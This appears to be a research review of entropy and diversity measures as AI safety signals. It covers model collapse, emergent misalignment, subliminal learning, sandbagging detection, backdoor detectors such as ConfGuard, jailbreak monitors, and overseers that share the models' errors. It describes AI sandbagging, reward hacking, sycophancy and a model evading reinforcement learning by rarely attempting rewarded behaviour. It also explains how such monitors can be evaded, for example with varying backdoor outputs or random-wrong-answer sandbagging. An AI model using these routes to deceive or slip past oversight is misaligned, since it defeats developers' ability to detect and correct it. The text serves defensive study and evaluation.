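Without real text, entropy fell below half its starting value (1.74) at generation 4, three generations before the visible collapse. But perplexity had more than doubled from its best value by then, so an alarm set at twice the best perplexity would have gone off at the same time.

With 10% real text, the entropy alarm went off at generation 2, although this series never collapsed and ended with a better perplexity than it started with. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because the healthy series' entropy fell to 1.69, lower than the collapsing series had reached before its perplexity jumped. The perplexity alarm would not have gone off for the healthy series. These are single runs of a small model, but they suggest that falling entropy can accompany stable training as well as collapse.

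Zhang also used entropy to decide how much model-written text to include in each generation. This prevented collapse in the story experiment, with a final perplexity of 11.9. Fixing the share at the average from the monitored runs gave 10.9, but Zhang points out that he could choose that share only because he had already done those runs.

Other papers disagree about whether entropy can give early warning of collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) found that the entropy of the training set fell steeply over generations of image models, closely tracking a shift from creating new images to copying old ones. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) claims that collapse is abrupt in the class of models it studies, so entropy can't give advance warning there.

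Both kinds of study follow a known sequence of generations, but an auditor of a web crawl usually doesn't know which documents a model wrote. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies describe collapse but offer no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled corpus is affected. Based on its review of the theory, the paper also favours using measures sensitive to rare content rather than using averages.

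### Which kind of diversity protects a corpus

Different measures of training-data diversity can give opposite predictions about losses in the quality and diversity of model output. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) tested which properties of human text predicted these losses. The study divided human text from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia into 800 clusters and trained 20 generations of models on each, using models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Model-written text made up an eighth or a quarter of the newly added data.

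Clusters with more varied wording lost more quality and diversity. Clusters with more varied meanings lost less quality, but across all the data, variety of meaning didn't significantly predict losses of diversity. An auditor who relied on n-gram counts could therefore rate the most vulnerable text as the healthiest.

These are correlations across clusters that also differed in other ways, and the models generated only short texts. Kovač and colleagues controlled for six properties, including text quality and length, but varied wording could still be a proxy for something they didn't measure. They also found that text from one website mostly affected what models generated in that website's style. A diversity score for the whole corpus could therefore miss losses on one part of the web.

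### Varied harmful data

Emergent misalignment is a model's tendency to behave badly on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code. Betley and co-workers reported the effect in 2025. They also varied the number of distinct examples while keeping the number of training steps fixed, and found that models trained on fewer distinct examples gave fewer misaligned answers. A model may simply memorize a few repeated examples but learn a general habit from many different ones, in which case more varied harmful data would do more damage.

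The number of harmful examples in a training set is, by itself, a poor predictor of how misaligned the trained model will be. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) removed 20% of the harmful examples from a training set, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by 5 percentage points or rose by 10, depending on which examples it removed. The most influential examples also differed between model families and sizes, so an auditor can't rank them once and reuse the ranking for every model.

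*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed the format but not the content of the prompts in three datasets (bad medical advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences and insecure code), and found that emergent misalignment depended on the format. A diversity measure that captures only meaning would miss such differences in format.

The same paper compared the internal changes that different datasets caused in an Olmo model. For each dataset, it extracted a direction in the model's activations associated with misaligned answers. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), while those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Datasets on different subjects can therefore change a model in similar ways, so counting subjects may overstate how varied the harmful data are.

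Many datasets now allow a direct test of what diversity measures can detect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) collected 41 datasets that researchers had reported to cause emergent misalignment, and in 30 of them each prompt has both a harmful and a harmless answer. Any measure computed on the prompts alone is identical for the harmful and harmless versions. A measure computed on the answers could differ, but harmful answers aren't necessarily more or less varied than harmless ones.

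### Does broader safety data generalise better?

The same reasoning suggests that varied examples of good behaviour should teach a more general habit than many examples of one kind. Direct evidence for this seems to be lacking. A clean experiment would keep the number of safety examples fixed, vary only how many kinds of situation they cover, and test the models on situations outside all the training sets. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) provides suitable data, with good and bad answers for 12 combinations of subject and task and 4,500 examples of each. An experimenter could train one model on 4,000 good answers from one combination and another on 4,000 spread across eleven, then test both on the twelfth.

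Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, offer a theoretical reason to expect that breadth can help. Models that perform equally well on the training data can behave differently elsewhere, and learning may favour a simple solution over a more accurate one. In their Bayesian account, a solution's disadvantage after n examples is approximately

(average loss) × n + (complexity) × ln n

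Suppose a simple but unsafe solution has an average loss 0.01 nats higher than a safe one, but a complexity 10 units lower. With n training examples, the unsafe solution is favoured while 0.01n is less than 10 ln n, which holds up to about 9,100 examples. If more varied examples raise the difference in loss to 0.1 nats, the safe solution is favoured after about 650. Added variety helps here only if the two solutions behave differently on the new examples. A thousand new topics on which both refuse politely would raise the diversity score without changing which solution is favoured. This account describes Bayesian inference, which real training may not follow closely.

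Adding safe data also does not fully counteract harmful data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that Kaczér and co-workers tested several ways to prevent emergent misalignment, including mixing in automatically selected safe examples. No method fully prevented the broader misalignment while preserving what the model learned from the narrow data.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Subliminal learning is hard to detect with any measure in this section. In 2025, Cloud and co-workers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal far more often, although the data contained nothing about animals. Misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

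The data must differ statistically from numbers written by a teacher without the trait, or the student would have nothing to learn from. But the trait may change which numbers appear without changing how varied they are, so entropy may stay the same. Better embeddings wouldn't help detect the difference, because the numbers have no meaning related to the trait.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The same file can therefore change one model and leave another unaffected. A measure computed only from the text gives the file a single score, which can't correctly predict the effect on both models. Detecting the problem requires information about the student, such as how its behaviour changes after training on a small part of the file, or about where the data came from.

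### Why more diversity is not safer

Suppose a corpus of 10,000 documents contains 100 harmful ones and no duplicates among the rest. The effective number of documents is about 9,550 if the harmful documents are copies of a single text, and 10,000 if they are all different. The corpus with varied harmful documents scores as more diverse, yet Betley and co-workers' result suggests that those documents could do more damage. Deleting all but one of the duplicates from the corpus with copies would also raise its diversity relative to its size, but would make it safer.

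Diversity measures are most useful when the problem is repetition or lost variety. Developers have good reason to count duplicates and to compare a corpus that includes model-written text with a saved copy of the original data. They should also track perplexity on real text, since entropy alone raised a false alarm in Zhang's experiment. The evidence doesn't support using a corpus-wide diversity score to conclude that a dataset is free of leaked questions, harmful examples or hidden traits.

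## Output diversity as a safety signal

A model's answers show the behaviour that a safety monitor is meant to catch more directly than its training data does. Researchers have proposed using entropy measures to detect deliberate underperformance, hidden backdoors, and prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In each case, the measure must be practical to estimate, change when something unsafe happens, remain stable otherwise, and be hard for the unsafe system to keep at normal levels.

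### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer could mistakenly release a dangerous model that hid its abilities this way. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, looked for signs of sandbagging in the positions of a model's multiple-choice answers. An honest model's answers should fall fairly evenly across the positions, while a model trying to fail might favour a few letters.

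Cacioli gave three small models 2,000 ten-option questions, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an explicit instruction to underperform. He divided the entropy of the answer positions by its maximum, ln 10, so an even spread scores 1.

| Model | Normalised entropy, honest → sandbagging | Accuracy, honest → sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.972 → 0.681 | 38.0% → 21.7% |
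| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.969 → 0.974 | 45.1% → 43.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.988 → 0.983 | 43.0% → 40.5% |

Only Llama-3-8B complied. Its effective number of positions fell from 9.4 to 4.8, and it chose option E for 51% of the questions. The other two models lost little accuracy, so their results can't show whether entropy would have fallen if they had complied.

Cacioli then rotated the options to check whether Llama was following positions or content. His preregistered main test required the model to keep the same letter on more than half of the questions. It did so on 37.3%, an ambiguous result. Supporting analyses, also planned in advance, favoured the explanation that it was following positions. Only 2.5% of answers would have had to change position to restore the distribution from before the rotation, compared with 48.1% to turn the honest distribution into the sandbagging one. Accuracy under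 sandbagging was 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

Entropy is easy to estimate here because there are only ten outcomes. With 100 answers, the plug-in estimate has a bias of about 0.02 on the normalised scale and a typical error of about 0.05, so a drop of 0.29 would stand out.

The false-positive rate is unknown and could be high. If an honest model knows 40% of the answers and chooses E whenever it doesn't know, its normalised entropy is 0.63, lower than the sandbagging Llama's. The measure would also miss a model that sandbags by recognising the correct answer and picking one of the other nine at random, because its score would stay near 1. Cacioli suggests that the measure may become less useful as models become more sophisticated.

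### Backdoors that produce a fixed text

STRIP, which Gao and co-workers proposed in 2019 for image classifiers, detects backdoors by looking for unusually stable predictions. It blends an incoming image separately with each of several clean ones and measures the entropy of the predicted classes. Blending normally changes the prediction, but a trigger still forces the attacker's chosen class, so the entropy stays near zero.

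*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to language models. Suppose an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with the same target text, and the developer trains on the data three times. The model sees the target text 3,000 times but each clean example three times. It memorises the target, so once the trigger has started that text, the model predicts nearly every token with certainty, whereas ordinary answers contain points where several continuations are plausible.

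ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens whose top probability is above 0.99 and raises an alarm when the count exceeds ten. Each counted token has an entropy below about 0.17 nats, even with a vocabulary of 100,000. The detector needs only the top probability at each step, so it can run while the model generates text.

Wang and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with five kinds of trigger. They report that ConfGuard caught nearly all triggered answers, with very few false alarms in most settings. A simpler detector based on perplexity caught 89% of triggered answers from Llama on one question set but also flagged 53% of clean answers.

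These conditions suited the detector because the attacker's text was always the same and made up a tenth of the training examples. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a backdoor that produced different gibberish each time. Random tokens have high entropy, so ConfGuard's count would keep resetting. Their other backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, so its output varied with the request. Software licences, famous quotations and standard refusals can also contain long runs of near-certain tokens, so the false-alarm rate would depend on how much of this harmless text is in the traffic.

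*BackFlush* (2026) objects that ConfGuard becomes impractical when one trigger has several target texts. The objection is only partly convincing. If a trigger leads to four texts equally often, the token where they diverge has a top probability of about 0.25, which resets the count. But the rest of the chosen text can still be almost certain, so the detector would fail only if that remainder was short or kept branching.

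### Searching without the trigger

An output monitor can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so developers want to find backdoors before release. One approach is to sample from the model without a prompt, in the hope that it reproduces poisoned training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 such samples from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one sample was about Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The paper's anomaly score ranked that sample second, but the samples ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

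Feeding a model's outputs back to it as inputs also gave a weak signal. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on six backdoored models, with 20 starting prompts each. Triggers appeared in 0% to 7% of iterations, even though 80% of the user messages in the training data were trigger prompts.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner adds further steps, searching memorised text for recurring strings and then ranking them as possible triggers by how they change the model's output distribution and internal attention patterns. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The scanner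 may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

### Jailbreak attempts

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. If the prompt creates a conflict between following instructions and refusing, the model's repeated answers to it might include both refusals and harmful instructions, which would give high semantic entropy.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a test of semantic entropy as a jailbreak detector on Llama and Qwen models. Semantic entropy missed 85–98% of the jailbreak prompts, and simpler consistency measures did better. Uniformly worded refusals accounted for 73–97% of the misses. Semantic entropy has the same weakness when it is used to detect errors, because it misses wrong answers that are uniform.

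A refused jailbreak counts as a miss if the operator wants the monitor to identify users attempting jailbreaks. If the operator only wants to block harmful answers, no alarm is needed because the model has already refused, so the 85–98% figure overstates the failure.

The exact rates also deserve caution. Trehan and Chopra were studying whether AI systems can do research, so AI systems did at least 95% of the study's experimental design, coding and writing. People had to identify degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers rated the paper a borderline accept. The study also grouped answers by embeddings instead of mutual entailment.

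*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) measured the surprisal of the first ten tokens of each answer. The score is an average that gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes the meaning. The table shows typical scores for 50 prompts of each kind.

| Model | Harmless prompts | Plain harmful prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
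|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |

Successful jailbreaks raised the score for the Llama and Mistral models but not for Vicuna. Rubenbauer and colleagues suggest that the method needs a model with strong safety training, which Vicuna lacks. Falcon3 refused every jailbreak, and its scores were low because it was confident in its refusals.

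The results don't establish that harmfulness raised the score, because the jailbreak prompts also contained features that the harmless prompts lacked, such as randomly inserted colour words and instructions to play an evil villain. These strange features may lead to surprising answers even when the request is innocent. Adding them to harmless requests would test this.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, converted the hidden state at an intermediate layer into a next-token distribution and computed its entropy at every token of the prompt. For two of the three models, the best score for detecting harmful prompts was the share of steps at which entropy moved in a particular direction. About 69% of the way through the layers, this score's average AUROC was 0.941 for Llama and Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma. Harmful prompts lowered entropy in Llama and Qwen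 but raised it in Gemma, so the researchers had to determine the direction separately for each model.

The score failed when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, with AUROC falling to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma. Values below 0.5 mean that the score tended to rank the harmless look-alikes as more suspicious than the harmful prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is constructed. They describe it as a comparison with a chosen set of harmless prompts and say it can't identify harmful content by itself. They did not check whether the models complied.

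An attacker or a model that optimises against a known entropy score may be able to keep the score in its normal range, and neither jailbreak study tested this.

### Low entropy at both extremes

In Llama-3-8B, sandbagging lowered the entropy of answer positions, while successful jailbreaks raised the surprise of the first few tokens. A general alarm for abnormal entropy would therefore have to track both increases and decreases in several measures, and each added threshold is another source of false alarms.

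Even a single measure can both rise and fall as behaviour gets worse. Suppose a model either refuses a harmful request or complies with it, and an attack gradually gets stronger.

| Share of answers that comply | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.056 nats |
| 50% | 0.693 nats |
| 99% | 0.056 nats |

A high-entropy alarm would go off when an attack works some of the time and stop once it works almost every time. A low-entropy alarm would go off both when the attack almost always fails and when it almost always works, so the monitor has to examine the content of the answers. *NegBLEURT Forest* (2025) does this by comparing answers with expected safe behaviour and flagging those that differ.

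Entropy is more useful when inconsistency is the problem. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) argues that overall refusal rates can hide contradictory decisions on harmless prompts with nearly the same meaning. For example, one chatbot might refuse the same 10% of harmless questions however users word them, while another refuses each question in only one of its ten wordings. Both refuse 10% of prompts, but the average entropy of the decision across wordings is zero for the first chatbot and 0.33 nats for the second. The difference would reveal that the second chatbot's decisions depend on wording, but not whether either chatbot is safe.

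### Alarms during training

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar outputs to related inputs or across repeated samples, so it can show how deliberately reducing variety affects safety. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani applied seven such methods to 108 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned to misbehave in controlled ways. The training generally reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. But it increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. More uniform outputs can therefore accompany safer or less safe behaviour, depending on the problem.

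These are outcomes of training and don't establish whether a change in entropy comes before reward hacking. A fall in entropy may also be ambiguous. Suppose a coding model passes half of its tests by solving the problem and half by recognising the test cases and returning the expected outputs. If training makes either method account for 99% of passes, the entropy over the two methods falls from 0.69 to 0.056 nats, so the fall alone can't distinguish solving from hacking. Policy entropy also often collapses during ordinary reinforcement learning, so an alarm for falling entropy would interrupt healthy runs too. Sorting a sample of rewarded answers by method and tracking each method's share would be more informative.

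A model could also resist reinforcement learning by rarely trying the behaviour that developers want to reward. If it tries the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in 100, the entropy of "tried it or not" falls by only 0.055 nats, but the chance that a batch of 64 attempts includes the behaviour, so that training can reward it, falls from 47% to 0.6%. A low count doesn't show whether the model is avoiding the behaviour or is incapable of it, so the developer would need to compare the count with how often the model succeeds when explicitly told to do it.

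### When most alarms are false

Most conversations are harmless, so even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and one conversation in 1,000 is unsafe. Among a million conversations:

- 1,000 are unsafe, and the detector catches 900.
- 999,000 are safe, and the detector flags 49,950.

Only 900 of the 50,850 alarms, or 1.8%, are true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

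Published tests often understate the share of alarms that would be false in normal use, because attacks make up a far larger share of test prompts than of normal traffic. Rubenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at the 75th percentile of scores for harmless prompts, so about a quarter of harmless prompts trigger an alarm by design. A third of the prompts in their main test were jailbreaks, and 72% of the alarms for Llama-3-8B were correct. With the same threshold and one jailbreak per 1,000 prompts, only 0.4% of alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every jailbreak.

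In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi examines five production classifiers and argues that none offers thresholds with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Punjabi proposes a permutation test that compares a prompt's score with the scores of harmless paraphrases. If the prompt is also harmless and statistically interchangeable with 19 paraphrases, it has a one in 20 chance of scoring highest, so an alarm that goes off only for the highest score has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Reaching 0.09% would take more than 1,100 comparison scores. An operator could apply the same method to entropy, but the guarantee holds only if the prompts are interchangeable.

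A detector with many false alarms can still be useful as a low-compute first filter. If a second detector with the same error rates checks the flagged conversations and makes its errors independently, it leaves 810 true alarms and about 2,500 false ones, so 24% of the remaining alarms are true. If it wrongly flags the same harmless conversations as the first, it removes none of the false alarms.

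### Overseers that make the same mistakes

The second check is often another language model, so its errors may resemble those of the model it oversees. In that case, the relevant diversity is between models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes.

The obvious objection is that accurate models agree more often simply because they are right more often. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on correctness 82% of the time. At 50% accuracy, they would agree only 50% of the time. Goel and colleagues therefore build on a measure that adjusts for chance agreement:

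κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means complete agreement. The paper's version, CAPA, also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer. CAPA's observed agreement is the average chance that an answer drawn from one model matches an answer drawn from the other.

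A moderate value of κ can seriously weaken oversight. Suppose an overseer and the model it checks are each right 90% of the time, and the overseer detects errors by comparing the model's answers with its own. If their errors are independent (κ = 0), the overseer is also wrong on 10% of the questions the model gets wrong. If κ is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of all questions, so the overseer is wrong on 55% of the questions the model gets wrong.

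Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike, even after the adjustment for chance.

They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's free-text answers correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Qwen2.5-7B was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). Across nine judges, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

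The adjustment doesn't remove the effect of difficulty. Suppose two models answer every easy question correctly and get 20% of hard questions right, with independent errors on the hard ones. If half the questions are easy, each model has an accuracy of 60%. They agree on correctness 84% of the time, against 52% expected by chance, so κ is 0.67 even though their errors on hard questions are independent. Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The cause matters less for oversight than the result, because an overseer that finds the same questions hard will still miss the errors.

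The models date from before February 2025, and multiple-choice tests may not represent free-form oversight. Parikh's 2026 census found strong agreement between newer models' one-word answers, but those answers were preferences, so none was correct or incorrect. A low κ also doesn't make a model a good overseer, since a model that guesses at random has a κ near zero. A developer should instead measure what share of the overseen model's errors each candidate overseer catches.

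### Comparing answers with a stored baseline

An operator who has stored answers from a trusted version of the model can use a two-sample test to check whether new answers come from the same distribution. This test can detect changes that entropy misses. If a model's compliance with harmful requests rises from 1% to 99%, the entropy of its choice between complying and refusing stays the same, but 98% of its answers to those requests would have to change to restore the original distribution.

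A permutation test works for almost any measure of the difference:

1. Collect answers from the trusted and current versions, using the same prompts and sampling settings.
2. Compute the distance between the two sets of answers.
3. Within each prompt, randomly reassign the answers to "trusted" and "current", then recompute the distance. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Count how many of the 1,000 distances, including the original, are at least as large as the original. Divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

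If the version makes no difference, the original distance has no more than a 5% chance of giving a p-value of 0.05 or less.

For free text, a similarity kernel can supply the distance:

(average similarity within the old answers) + (average similarity within the new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

Suppose a model's old refusals have an average similarity of 0.9 to each other, its new harmful answers also have 0.9, and the average similarity between the two sets is 0.2. The distance between the two sets is 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. The mean pairwise distance within each set is 0.1, so a diversity monitor would detect no change.

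Cacioli's results show the same advantage. Comparing position distributions distinguished Llama's honest answers from its sandbagged ones. For Qwen, which had not complied, a chi-square test on the rotated questions found no significant difference between the two conditions (p = 0.305). Unlike entropy, such a comparison would also detect a model that switched its most frequent answer from E to A.

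Two-sample tests, like any comparison with a baseline, also react to harmless changes such as reworded refusals. With enough data, they detect differences too small to matter. For example, with 100,000 independent answers from each version, a change from 50% to 51% in the share of one answer is highly significant. The operator should therefore set a minimum size for the difference as well as a p-value. Repeated testing adds false alarms, since a daily test at the 5% level would produce about 18 a year even if nothing changed.

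The baseline also has to be trustworthy. Cacioli had honest answers for comparison because he controlled the instruction. If a model sandbags in every test, the developer will store sandbagged answers as the baseline, and later tests will show no difference.

### Consistency checks in practice

The production classifiers that Punjabi audited, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI Moderation, judge content directly. Measures of variety may be coming into use alongside them. According to RSA Conference, which organises cybersecurity events, industry guidelines have started to suggest consistency measures but rarely explain how to implement them. One suggested use is to discard inconsistent outputs from an automated agent that sorts security alerts. This could remove decisions that depend on chance but would keep any mistake the agent makes every time.
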